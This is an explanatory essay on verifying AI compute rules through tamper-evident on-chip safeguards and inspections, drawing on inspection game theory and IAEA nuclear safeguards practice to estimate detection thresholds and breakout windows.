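# Combining on-chip safeguards with inspections to detect tampering with AI chips

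## Why detecting tampering might be enough

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialized for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU) for data centers, such as Nvidia's H100. Developers of leading AI models need many accelerators at once because a training run (the long computation in which a model learns from its data) is far too large for one chip. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes runs that occupy hundreds or thousands of linked accelerators for weeks or months. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a frontier developer using more than 100,000 H100s.

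AI chips are a practical target for rules about AI because, unlike data sets and algorithms, which anyone can copy, they are physical objects whose production is controlled by a handful of companies. These rules could be national regulations, export controls or perhaps one day a treaty between rival states. Several proposals would enforce them partly through on-chip safeguards, which are features in a chip's hardware or firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs the device) that record, report or limit how the chip's holder uses it.

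Most proposals combine a few features. With signed firmware, the chip starts only if its firmware carries an approved cryptographic signature, so the holder cannot swap in a version without the safeguards. An activity log records the chip's work. In Shavit's design, the firmware occasionally stores a short fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for an inspector to read later. With remote attestation, the chip sends a signed message that proves its identity and firmware to a distant party. A usage license permits a set amount of computation. The chip meters its use and slows down or stops when the license runs out. According to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, similar features keep unauthorized apps off iPhones, let Google check remotely on the chips in its data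 centers, and help stop cheating in video games.

What changes with AI rules is who might attack. Hardware security has mostly served to protect the user of a device, and here the user is the suspect. The operator, meaning the company or state that holds the chips, may want to break the rules and has the hardware in its own building. The inspector, who may work for a regulator, a rival state or an international body, sees it only now and then. (Many papers call the two sides "prover" and "verifier".)

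### Hardware that resists, records or reacts

O'Gara and colleagues define four ways engineers can respond to that problem. Tamper-proof hardware would defeat every relevant attacker. Tamper-resistant hardware makes an attack too expensive for some attackers, but not all. Tamper-evident hardware shows a mark after interference, which an inspector can find quickly and cheaply, but it does not prevent the interference. Tamper-responsive hardware detects interference and reacts immediately, without an inspector present. For example, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which an intrusion into the enclosure wipes the chip's secret keys and can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip.

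Disabling a chip in response to tampering requires sensors and a power supply that works even when the machine is unplugged, and a false trigger can disable a healthy chip. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), tamper-evident enclosures could be faster and simpler to build because they probably need neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism. The paper says they suit situations where an inspector can reach the accelerators and nobody needs to prevent misuse immediately.

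### Why few expect a chip to hold out

The argument for settling for detection starts from doubt that chips can be made to resist tampering. According to Shavit, hardware security specialists generally accept that an attacker with unlimited physical access can undermine both attestation and the enforcement of signed firmware. CNAS reports the same weakness in the widely used H100, whose features for keeping data private during computation do not protect against someone with physical access to the chip.

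Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed the record of hardware security and interviewed 18 experts. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that held a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies of this type. Some products have improved. Publicly known methods for breaking into an iPhone's startup process, for example, now work only on phones with software several years old. But several of the difficulties are inherent in securing AI chips. Security features can slow chips down and delay their release, and buyers pay for speed. A rival state may distrust the factory as well as the operator. A flaw in the silicon usually stays for the life of the chip, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost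 $120 billion.

Although a chip's safeguards will eventually be defeated, the time this takes and the number of chips affected can vary. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects to treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property and ranks attackers in three tiers. Less capable attackers mostly exploit logical flaws, such as weak firmware checks, which current techniques can in principle fix. Physical attacks become realistic as attackers grow more capable, though at first only on selected chips and not on an industrial scale. The difference between breaking one chip and breaking thousands matters because an operator needs thousands to train a large model in secret. Below, "time to tamper" means the time an operator needs to defeat the safeguards on enough chips to matter.

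Designers can try to make tampering take longer. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks through a chip, each of which checks for a current authorization, so that attackers have no single point of failure to target. This would help only future generations of chips. O'Gara and colleagues add that accelerators have short working lives, which they assume to be around three years, so if manufacturers fix the known flaws in each new generation, attackers have to start again. But nobody in this literature promises more than delay against a determined state. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that full assurance against a highly capable attacker will arrive soon "(if ever)".

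Shavit proposes inspecting the chips later for signs of tampering. He argues that most attacks on hardware require physical damage, which would be hard for an operator to hide from an inspector, especially if the chip came in tamper-evident packaging. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) similarly concludes that tamper-evident chips could be secure enough where occasional physical inspections are possible.

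### An attacker who must stay hidden

A trace of tampering is useful only if the operator cares whether an inspector finds it. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) proposed a model of a cheat who does care. This "covert adversary" will cheat by any available means but does not want to get caught. The paper deals with secure computation, in which parties who distrust each other calculate a joint result, such as the winner of an auction, without showing each other their inputs. Earlier work had mostly assumed either a "semi-honest" party, who follows the protocol but snoops on what passes through it, or a "malicious" party, who will do anything to cheat. Defenses against snooping alone were too weak for many uses, and defenses against malicious parties were too slow to be practical. Aumann and Lindell thought the covert adversary fairly described much business, political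 and diplomatic behavior, where exposure brings embarrassment and a damaged reputation.

They defined a deterrence factor, ε, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. If some strategy lets the adversary cheat successfully with probability *p*, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least ε × *p*. This guarantees only that cheating carries a known risk, not that it will fail, but the weaker guarantee allows a much more efficient defense. In their general protocol, one party prepares several scrambled copies of the computation and the other opens all but one to check them. A cheat who corrupts one of ten copies escapes only if that copy is the one left unopened. With three copies, and a matching precaution for the inputs, ε is 1/2; with ten it is about 9/10. Random inspection of chips uses the same logic but is at a disadvantage, because an inspector will open only a small share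 of the chips rather than nearly all of them.

CNAS and, following it, O'Gara and colleagues classify the settings in which a safeguard might have to work by how much attackers will spend and how much they want to avoid discovery. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial one, they will spend heavily but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial one, they spend heavily and do not care who finds out. Tamper evidence is nearly worthless against this last kind of attacker, the overt adversary, who is not trying to hide the tampering. Stopping an overt adversary takes hardware that resists tampering or disables itself.

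Cankaya describes the attacker's need for secrecy as an inversion of the "fortress problem", in which the defender has to hold every wall every time because a besieger who fails can try again. An operator who must keep tampering hidden can't try again once discovered, so every attempt has to escape detection. Suppose the operator needs to tamper with 500 chips, and an inspector has a 1 percent chance of discovering each one, independently of the rest. The chance that all 500 stay hidden is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent.

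That result depends largely on the assumption that the chance of detecting tampering on one chip is independent of the others. An operator would probably use one method on all 500 chips, and if that method leaves no trace on one chip, it may leave none on any. Cankaya concedes that a state can rehearse attacks in secret on replicas until they work reliably, but argues that layered defenses force the attacker to get past every layer at once on every attempt, which is still harder than attacking openly.

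An operator stays covert only while it would lose more from exposure than it would gain from the violation. That balance can shift, for example in the last week of a secret four-month training run. The compute breakout window is the time from the first tampered chip to the completion of a prohibited computation, and near its end an operator may refuse to let inspectors in. Shavit, and Baker and colleagues, would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt. That rule would settle what a refusal means, but it would not stop the run.

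### Five conditions

The argument that detection might be enough comes down to five claims about the world.

1. Tampering leaves a lasting trace. Shavit says this of "most" hardware attacks, and an attack through a flaw in the firmware need not scratch anything. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, found limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice, and noted that AI chips are awkward to enclose because cooling and fast data links have to pass through the barrier. There is trouble further upstream too. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, concluded that no single technique gives sufficient protection against interference during design and manufacture, and a chip that someone altered before delivery may show an inspector no sign of later damage.

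2. A useful violation needs many chips. How true this is depends on the violation. By Shavit's arithmetic, which assumes that every chip works at full capacity, ten H100s could repeat the training computation of GPT-3, a leading model of 2020, in a year. A projected model with a trillion parameters would take about 4,000 H100s for a year, and one with ten trillion about 412,000. So the condition looks safe for the largest runs and hopeless for small ones, and CNAS warns that the hardware needed for any given capability keeps shrinking.

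3. An inspector reaches a tampered chip before the violation pays off. Inspectors have to know where the chips are and get through the door; MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify an AI agreement imagines visits to data centers, perhaps on the model of the START nuclear weapons treaty, to count chips and examine them for tampering. They also have to come in time. Shavit's worked example aims to detect a run within 30 days of its end, by which point the operator has the model. An inspector who wants to intervene earlier can set a lower threshold and sample continuously, at the price of more inspections.

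4. The inspector can tell the finding from a fault. In Aumann and Lindell's model, a trusted party announces who cheated. Hardware offers no such announcement. As Cankaya puts the difficulty, a failed check carries no label to say whether a covert attack caused it, or a cosmic ray, or a mistake in the inspector's own software. If the operator can always plead malfunction, deterrence weakens; if the inspector treats every malfunction as cheating, the agreement collapses.

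5. A finding has consequences. A regulator can fine a company or prosecute its managers. Between states the penalty is whatever the other parties are willing to impose, and an operator who expects a protest note and nothing more has little reason to stay covert in the first place.

The argument fails if any one of these five conditions fails. Someone who gave each condition a 90 percent chance of holding, and thought them independent, should give the whole argument a 59 percent chance. The following sections test the conditions against theory, engineering and history, using cases that range from the mathematics of inspection to the aftermath of broken treaties.

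### Secrets that inspection cannot recover

Even if all five conditions hold, some losses cannot be undone by detecting the tampering later. If an operator copies the private key out of one chip, it can sign false reports that appear to come from that chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe how the operator could defeat a location check by loading the key onto a second chip in a permitted country, which would answer the check while the first chip runs somewhere else. Because the operator needs to tamper with only one chip, random sampling will probably miss the theft. Giving each chip its own key at least confines the damage to that chip, which a secret shared across a product line would not do.

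Model weights and customers' data are exposed in the same way. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which adapts US government security controls to AI data centers, notes that sensitive data must be unencrypted during computation, which makes the computing cores a target for physical attack. Aumann and Lindell addressed the general problem of attackers keeping what they learn by writing a stronger version of their definition, in which an adversary whom the honest parties catch learns nothing. Without that rule, they remarked, the deterrent resembles a law that lets captured bank robbers keep the money. An inspector who discovers an opened chip months later can punish the operator but cannot recall the weights. The same is true once an illegal model has finished training, because, as Shavit notes, the operator can copy its weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. Protecting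 keys and weights therefore still depends on chips that resist attack or erase their secrets before an attacker reaches them.

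## The inspection game and when the risk of being caught deters

Aumann and Lindell's deterrence factor measures how likely the honest parties are to catch a cheat. How high it needs to be depends on what the cheat could win and lose. Suppose an operator gains G if it breaks a rule and nobody notices, loses L if an inspector catches it, and scores 0 if it complies. With a detection probability of *p*, cheating brings the operator (1 − *p*) × G − *p* × L on average. An operator who goes by averages will comply if that figure is negative, which happens when

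*p* > G / (G + L)

If an operator gains 10 from an undetected violation and loses 1 if caught, the inspector needs a detection probability above 10/11, or about 91 percent, to deter it. If the operator would lose 90, any probability above 10 percent is enough. Avenhaus (2004) derived the same threshold in *Applications of Inspection Games* for a state that has signed an arms control treaty. Cankaya applies similar reasoning to AI data centers.

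The threshold is the risk of being caught at which cheating stops being worthwhile, and it can be far below the risk at which cheating usually fails. In the second example, an operator who cheats anyway goes undetected almost nine times in ten. A low threshold therefore protects only against operators who have weighed the risk and reached roughly the same figures as the inspector.

### Dresher's game

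In practice an inspector has a limited number of visits, and the operator chooses when to cheat. Dresher, a mathematician at the research organization RAND, modeled this problem in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962). The paper's examples are inspecting items from an assembly line to check compliance with a limit on military production, and inspecting seismic events to check compliance with a ban on nuclear tests.

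The game has *n* periods, *m* inspections and at most one violation. The operator sees each inspection and knows how many remain. An inspection catches any violation in the same period but none from earlier periods. The operator scores +1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a detected one, and 0 for complying throughout. The inspector's score is the negative of the operator's.

The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspection. If the inspector inspects in period 1, an operator who violated in that period scores −1, while one who waited can violate safely in period 2 and scores +1. If the inspector saves the inspection for period 2, an operator who violates in period 1 scores +1, while one who waits is certain to be inspected in period 2, so complies and scores 0.

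Let *x* be the chance that the inspector inspects in period 1. The operator's expected payoff is (1 − *x*) − *x* = 1 − 2*x* if it violates at once and *x* if it waits. The operator will choose the option with the larger payoff, so the inspector does best to make the two equal, which gives *x* = 1/3. The operator's expected payoff is then 1/3 either way, which is the value of the game.

For any number of periods and fewer inspections than periods, the value to the operator is

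C(*n* − 1, *m*) / [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)]

where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* things from *n*. With 12 months and 3 inspections, this is 165/299, or about 0.55. With 6 inspections it is 462/2,510, or about 0.18. The formula agrees with a more general one that von Stengel (2014) proved in *Recursive Inspection Games*, which also gives the inspector's best schedule. With 3 inspections for 12 months, the chance of a visit in the first month should be 67/299, or 22 percent. That is slightly less than an even spread would give, because the inspector has to keep something back for an operator who waits. An inspector with only one visit should give each of the first 11 months a chance of 1/13 and the last month 2/13.

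Much of the visits' effect comes from their random timing. If the inspector published the dates of six visits, the operator would violate in one of the other six months and score +1 every time, so the visits would achieve nothing. Six visits on random dates cut the operator's expected score to 0.18.

The operator's ability to count visits also matters. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, distinguish site visits, which the operator can observe, from remote or instrumental surveillance, which it may not notice. If the operator cannot see the inspections and the inspector spreads them evenly at random, each month has an *m*/12 chance of inspection. A violation is then worth 1 − 2*m*/12 to the operator, which can always comply and score 0.

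| Inspections in 12 months | Operator's expected score if it can count them | Operator's expected score if it cannot see them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0 |

The scores in the first column stay above zero while the inspector has fewer visits than months, because there is always some chance that the visits run out early and leave the operator free to violate without being caught. A harsher penalty lowers the scores but does not bring them to zero. In von Stengel's version, the operator loses *b* times as much from a violation that is caught as it would gain from a successful one. With 3 inspections, raising *b* from 1 to 10 cuts the operator's expected score from 0.55 to 0.05.

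An inspector can close the gap by dropping the fixed quota. Suppose the inspector tosses a fair coin every month and visits on heads. This averages six visits a year, but the inspector never runs out of visits, so a violation has an expected payoff of exactly 0 in every month. Weighting the coin slightly toward heads would make that payoff negative. The workload would be uneven, though. With a fair coin, about one year in 14 would have nine or more visits. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify an overall frequency of inspection, with a public randomizing device, instead of a fixed number.

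### Announcing the odds

Dresher scores each outcome for the inspector as the reverse of the operator's score, so the inspector prefers catching a violation (+1) to having no violation at all (0). For a treaty inspectorate, however, any violation is a failure. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (Maschler, 1966) dropped the assumption that the two scores are opposites, and also let the inspector announce the odds of an inspection in advance. The operator cannot make a similar announcement, because it has already promised to comply and so cannot openly threaten to cheat.

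The two-period game shows how much an announcement can help the inspector. Suppose the inspector loses 1 from a violation it misses, 1/2 from one it catches and nothing if the operator complies, and the operator's scores are unchanged. Without an announcement, the game has only one equilibrium, an outcome in which neither side gains by changing its own behavior alone. In this equilibrium, the inspector visits in period 1 with probability 1/3, and the operator violates in period 1 with probability 2/3. The operator also violates in period 2 if it waited and the inspector visited in period 1, so it violates in 7 games out of 9 overall. The inspector loses 2/3 on average.

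Suppose the inspector instead announces the same odds and decides whether to inspect by rolling a die that both sides can see. The operator is indifferent between violating at once and waiting, and a chance of inspection slightly above 1/3 would make waiting strictly better. So it waits, and violates only if the inspector uses up the inspection in period 1, which happens in one game out of three. The inspector's average loss falls from 2/3 to 1/3, although it inspects no more often than before. The operator's expected score stays at 1/3.

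Von Stengel extended this result to any number of periods and violations. In the extended game with an announced schedule, the operator complies as long as any inspections remain and cheats as often as it can once they run out. This behavior is another argument against a fixed quota.

The promise to inspect is hard to keep. If the operator complies because of the announcement, inspectors find nothing, and an inspector who decided each visit on its merits would stop visiting. The operator would notice and start to cheat. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls an inspector who can make a binding announcement a leader. To make its announcement binding, an inspectorate needs a budget that it cannot lose after a year without finding violations, and a random draw of visits that it cannot overrule. It can publish the odds of a visit but has to keep the date secret until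 the inspectors arrive.

### Do heavier penalties reduce cheating?

Under the threshold, a larger L should make up for a lower detection probability. Spengler, an economist at the University of York, traces this idea to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that the cheapest deterrent combines the heaviest penalty with the least detection. Tsebelis (1990) disputed it in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*. He found that when police and criminals respond to each other, a heavier penalty leaves the crime rate unchanged at equilibrium and makes the police enforce the law less often.

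For example, suppose a visit costs the inspector 1 and a missed violation costs it 20, while a violation it catches costs nothing further. The inspector is indifferent between visiting and not visiting only if the operator cheats 5 percent of the time, because 5 percent of 20 is 1. If the operator cheated more, the inspector would always visit, and if it cheated less, the inspector would never visit. Let G and L both be 10. The operator is then indifferent when the inspector visits half the time. If L rises to 90, visiting 10 percent of the time is enough to keep the operator indifferent. The inspector spends less on visits under the heavier penalty, but the operator still cheats 5 percent of the time because that rate depends only on the inspector's costs.

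Tsebelis concluded that reducing crime requires changing the payoffs of the police. In the example, halving the cost of visits would halve the rate of cheating.

The result depends on the penalty not affecting the inspector's payoffs, but it often does. In Avenhaus's model of ticket checks on Munich's public transport, the transport association keeps the fines, so a higher fine makes each check more profitable. At equilibrium, the share of passengers who travel without a ticket equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, so doubling the fine would halve that share. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), a working paper on tax evasion, calls Tsebelis's result misleading, partly because the two sides' payoffs are not independent. *Does Punishment Matter?*, which rebuilt the game using findings from mostly British studies, also concluded that severity may affect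 offending, though it found that rewarding law-abiding people was a more certain way to reduce it.

The stronger reply is for the inspector to announce a visit rate just above G / (G + L) and commit to it. The operator then has no reason to cheat, because the inspector will keep to that rate whether or not visits seem worth the trouble. In the example, the rate would be a little over 50 percent when L is 10 and a little over 10 percent when L is 90. The heavier penalty still reduces the number of visits needed, but now the operator complies in both cases.

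Tsebelis's warning applies to inspectorates that cannot commit in advance to a rate of inspection. If a legislature raises the fines for tampering with AI chips and the enforcement agency responds by cutting inspections, the two changes can cancel out. A treaty has the same weakness if each round of inspections depends on a political decision.

The Munich figures also illustrate what happens when checks are not random. By Avenhaus's account, the city's ratio of fare to fine roughly matched the optimal rate of checks. Under the model, fines should then have covered the cost of the inspectors, but the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. One of Avenhaus's explanations is that habitual fare dodgers often recognize the inspectors before they can start work. A data center operator who hears about a visit while the inspectors are still applying for visas has the same advantage.

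### How well the assumptions fit AI chips

In Dresher's game, the payoffs are known. For AI chips, an inspector has to guess what a secret training run is worth to the operator, and the operator may not know either. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish between finding violations and deterring them. The best schedule for finding a violation as quickly as possible, assuming one occurs, depends only on technical quantities such as the chance that an inspection detects it. Deterrence also depends on political quantities, namely each side's gains and losses. An inspectorate can therefore design a good search without knowing G and L, but it can't know whether the search deters anyone. The cautious approach is to plan for the largest plausible G and the smallest plausible L.

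The game also allows only one violation. Cankaya leaves open whether an operator would need one secret training run or several to defeat an agreed slowdown. Von Stengel proved that allowing several violations does not change the inspector's best schedule, provided that the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward. The expected damage is much greater, however. With 12 months and 3 inspections, an operator who cheats as often as possible expects to score 1.66, three times the figure for a single violation.

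A long training run better fits another of von Stengel's cases, in which a state steals nuclear material in several steps and gets the main reward only when it has enough for a bomb. Suppose that a secret run needs three months without an inspection and that the first two months are worth nothing by themselves. The operator's expected score falls from 0.55 to 0.28 with 3 inspections, and from 0.18 to 0.03 with 6, even though an operator caught in one of the first two months faces no penalty beyond the end of the game. Inspections are much more effective against violations that take time, which supports the view that large training runs are easier to deter than brief misuse.

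In Dresher's game, an inspection cannot detect a violation from an earlier period. This assumption is too pessimistic for tamper-evident chips, because if tampering leaves a lasting mark, an inspection in December can detect what happened in March. Avenhaus analyzes a similar case, in which a thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to find any violation, and the operator gains more the longer the violation goes undetected. The inspector then has to find the violation soon enough, and extra inspections during the year shorten the time to detection.

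In the other direction, the game assumes that inspectors never make mistakes. An inspector who opens a sample of the chips may miss the altered ones, or may fail to notice that a chip in the sample was altered. If a visit has only a 60 percent chance of detecting tampering, the detection probability in any month is 60 percent of the chance of a visit. With G equal to L, the inspector would have to visit in more than 83 percent of months to reach the threshold of one half. With G twice as large as L, the threshold is 67 percent, and even a visit every month would not be enough.

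False alarms weaken deterrence too, because they make honesty less rewarding. In Avenhaus's model, an honest operator pays a cost F whenever an inspector wrongly accuses it, which happens with a probability of α. Cheating then fails to pay only if

*p* > (G + α × F) / (G + L)

Let G and L be 10 again, and suppose that an honest operator is falsely accused in one inspection out of five and loses 5 each time. The threshold rises from 50 to 55 percent. A more sensitive test would catch more cheating but also produce more false alarms, so the inspector has to set the detection rate and the false-alarm rate together.

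False alarms also prevent full compliance when the inspector can choose whether to inspect. If the operator never cheated, inspections would produce only false accusations, so the inspector would stop inspecting and the operator would then start cheating. Avenhaus found that announcing the policy solves this problem too. The operator complies if the inspector always inspects and publicly commits to a false alarm rate high enough to make the test sufficiently sensitive. Some inspections will still lead to false accusations against the honest operator, so the agreement has to be able to continue after them.

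### When the prize is winning an AI race

A fine can easily exceed what a company gains from breaking an export rule. The gain G may be far larger for states that believe they are racing for decisive power. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models such a race with states that value their capability relative to their rival's, so a state that pauses alone loses security even if its own systems get no worse. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses the objection that such a race gives states a reason to break AI agreements. The side that defects first becomes more likely to win the race, although both sides lose the risk reduction the agreement gave them.

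If L stays fixed while G grows, the threshold approaches 100 percent. It is 91 percent when G is 10 times L, 99 percent when G is 100 times L, and 99.9 percent when G is 1,000 times L. Inspectors who found 95 percent of violations would deter operators only if G was less than 19 times L. Under these assumptions, no realistic schedule of inspections would deter a state that expects a secret training run to win the AI race.

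But L need not stay fixed. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between two rival countries. If one country catches the other advancing in secret, it resumes its own program, and the cheat is back in an open race, with its costs and its risk of catastrophe. In Gan's illustrative example, undetected cheating gains a country 0.7 compared with cooperation, and detected cheating loses it 1.5. A detection probability of 32 percent is therefore enough to deter. (Only a finding that arrives in time for the other side to respond counts as detection, and the time available shrinks during the pause because both countries' computing power keeps growing.)

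In that example, each country values control of the outcome at 4 and everything else about survival at 1. If the value of control rises to 10 and Gan's other figures stay the same, the threshold rises to 54 percent. At 100 it is 68 percent, and it never exceeds 70 percent however valuable control becomes, because a cheat who gets caught also has more to lose. Under the agreement, it could expect a half share of control at low risk. In the open race it has the same share, but a much higher risk of a catastrophe that leaves nothing to control. The exact ceiling depends on Gan's assumed risks and shares, for which there is little evidence. Even with different assumptions, a penalty that grows with the value of control can keep deterring cheating after that value has become too high for a fixed fine or package of sanctions to work.

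Even in this more hopeful version, an operator who cheats anyway at the 32 percent threshold has a 68 percent chance of success. A country that would accept only a 5 percent chance of a successful breakout would need nearly eight times as much monitoring as deterrence alone requires. Gan notes that neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from cooperating.

The other side must also be willing to carry out the penalty. Gan's example assumes a 40 percent risk of catastrophe if both countries race, but the risk is about 80 percent in the scenario on which the wider model is based. At 80 percent, the leading country does better to keep waiting than to rejoin the race, even after catching its rival cheating. The rival can work this out in advance, so no amount of monitoring deters it. In Gan's calculation, the threat to rejoin the race becomes believable only after about six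 months of the pause, when safety research has made a race less likely to end in catastrophe.

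## Nuclear safeguards and how often to inspect

Dresher's game divides the year into periods but does not specify how long a period should be. An inspector of AI chips has to choose a length, because a visit can stop a violation only if it comes before the operator has finished. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, decides how often to inspect by first estimating how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into a bomb.

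### From bomb material to a calendar

The IAEA first sets an amount of material worth detecting. The 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which a state could conceivably build a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, which a state would have to enrich further. The figures allow for losses in manufacturing.

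The second step is to estimate the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimate assumes that the state has already built the necessary plants, tested the process on substitute materials and finished all the non-nuclear parts. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time. Baker (2023) reports in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, in practice, inspections are usually one, three or twelve months apart, depending on the material.

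| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Usual interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 12 months |

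In the first row, the time between inspections is longer than the time needed to make bomb parts. A state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish the parts about three weeks before the next one. The IAEA partly makes up for this with cameras, seals and extra inspections on random dates, and its standard agreement allows continuous inspection at plants that handle large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Baker also reports the criticisms that modern enrichment plants work much faster than those that existed when the agency set its intervals, and that a state might need only between an eighth and a half of a significant quantity to build a weapon.

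The third step is to choose a detection probability. The IAEA commonly plans its samples for a 20, 50 or 90 percent chance of detection, and Baker puts the agency's standard for the most sensitive materials at 90 to 95 percent. The actual chance can be lower than planned, because inspectors may fail to recognize a defective item in the sample.

Inspectors' chance of detecting an event, as opposed to a defective item, depends on how often they check and how long the evidence lasts (the "persistence time" in the glossary). If the operator can erase a camera recording after a week, inspectors need to check it weekly.

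None of these steps requires an estimate of how much a state values a bomb or how much it would lose if caught. The glossary describes the level of deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable" and assumes only that it rises with the agency's ability to detect. In Avenhaus and Krieger's terms, the IAEA has designed its inspections to be a good search and hopes that they will also deter.

The agency normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of an inspection at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week elsewhere, but it may make some routine inspections without notice. At fuel fabrication plants, the operator frequently declares its stocks and shipments in a secure electronic mailbox. Inspectors then arrive at short notice on a random date and compare the declarations with what they find. Because the operator files its figures before it knows about the visit, it cannot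 adjust them afterward. Inspectors also visit several sites at the same time, so that a state cannot fill a gap at one plant with material borrowed from another.

Both methods would suit data centers. An operator could log the location and repair history of every chip each day. Simultaneous visits would stop the operator from moving chips it hadn't tampered with to whichever building the inspectors had chosen.

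### What the inspectors missed

The IAEA has a strong record at declared sites. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the agency's comprehensive safeguards agreements, which date from the early 1970s. In North Korea, the first inspections showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared.

The failures of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) involved secret facilities that countries had not declared to it. Iraq used such facilities to come close to building nuclear weapons by the early 1990s, while the IAEA was inspecting its declared ones. Iran, Libya and Syria, which had the same kind of agreement with the IAEA, also built secret facilities that it failed to notice. In Syria, Israel bombed a building several years before the IAEA concluded that it had "very likely" been a reactor.

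The absence of diversions from declared sites suggests that regular inspection makes those sites an unattractive place to cheat. It does not show that inspections deter states from seeking a bomb, since at least four states that wanted one took another route. Regular visits to registered data centers would likewise discourage cheating with registered chips, but they would not affect chips that a smuggler or a secret factory had supplied to an unregistered building.

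After Iraq, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, an optional addition to states' agreements that lets inspectors visit almost any location. Agreements with this addition have had no known major failure, though Baker describes them as nearly untested against secret weapons work, with Iran as the one known case. Even with wider access, the agency has to know where to look, and for that it depends mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies. The agency also takes a long time to clear a country. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 states had Additional Protocols in force that year. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them, but in another 61 it could conclude this only for declared material.

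A successful secret program might never appear in such a record. Baker thinks there are probably few such programs, because states usually want others to know that they have nuclear weapons. That reasoning is weaker for AI, because an operator that has trained a prohibited model may gain more by using it quietly than by announcing it.

### How long an operator needs

To apply the IAEA's method to chips, an inspector first needs an equivalent of the significant quantity. The natural choice is an amount of computation, such as 10^26 arithmetic operations. Unlike 8 kg of plutonium, this does not correspond to a fixed amount of hardware, because an operator can use more chips for less time or fewer chips for longer. An H100 is rated at roughly 10^15 operations a second, so one kept 40 percent busy would need about 2.9 million days. The significant quantity would then be about 2.9 million chip-days,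 which could be 50,000 chips for 58 days or about 8,000 chips for a year.

The equivalent of conversion time has three parts, which discussions of "time to tamper" can easily run together.

The first part is the time needed to develop an attack, which means finding a method that defeats the safeguards and practicing it until it works reliably. This could take years. But the operator can do it in a laboratory, on chips outside the inspected fleet and perhaps before the agreement begins, so visits to data centers would not reveal it. The IAEA deals with the same problem by assuming that a state has already built and tested everything it needs. A cautious chip inspector would likewise count development time as zero. A new generation of chips with the known flaws fixed may force the operator to start again, but the inspector will not know how much progress the operator has made.

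The second part depends on how fast the operator can alter chips once it has a method. If each chip takes a technician one hour, altering 1,000 chips in an eight-hour day takes 125 technicians, and altering 100 takes 13. If the method exploits a firmware flaw and needs no physical access, the operator might alter the whole fleet overnight. Making each chip slower to open lengthens this part, even if it cannot prevent the attack.

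The third part is the time to compute. It overlaps with the second part if the operator starts using each chip as soon as it's altered. The compute breakout window covers both parts.

Suppose that an operator alters *r* chips a day at a steady rate and uses them at once. After *T* days it has altered *r* × *T* chips. On average each has worked for half that time, so together they have supplied *r* × *T*²/2 chip-days. If the run needs *W* chip-days, the window is

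*T* = √(2*W* / *r*)

With *W* at 2.9 million, the window is about 76 days at 1,000 chips a day and 241 days at 100 a day. Because of the square root, altering chips ten times more slowly makes the window only about three times longer.

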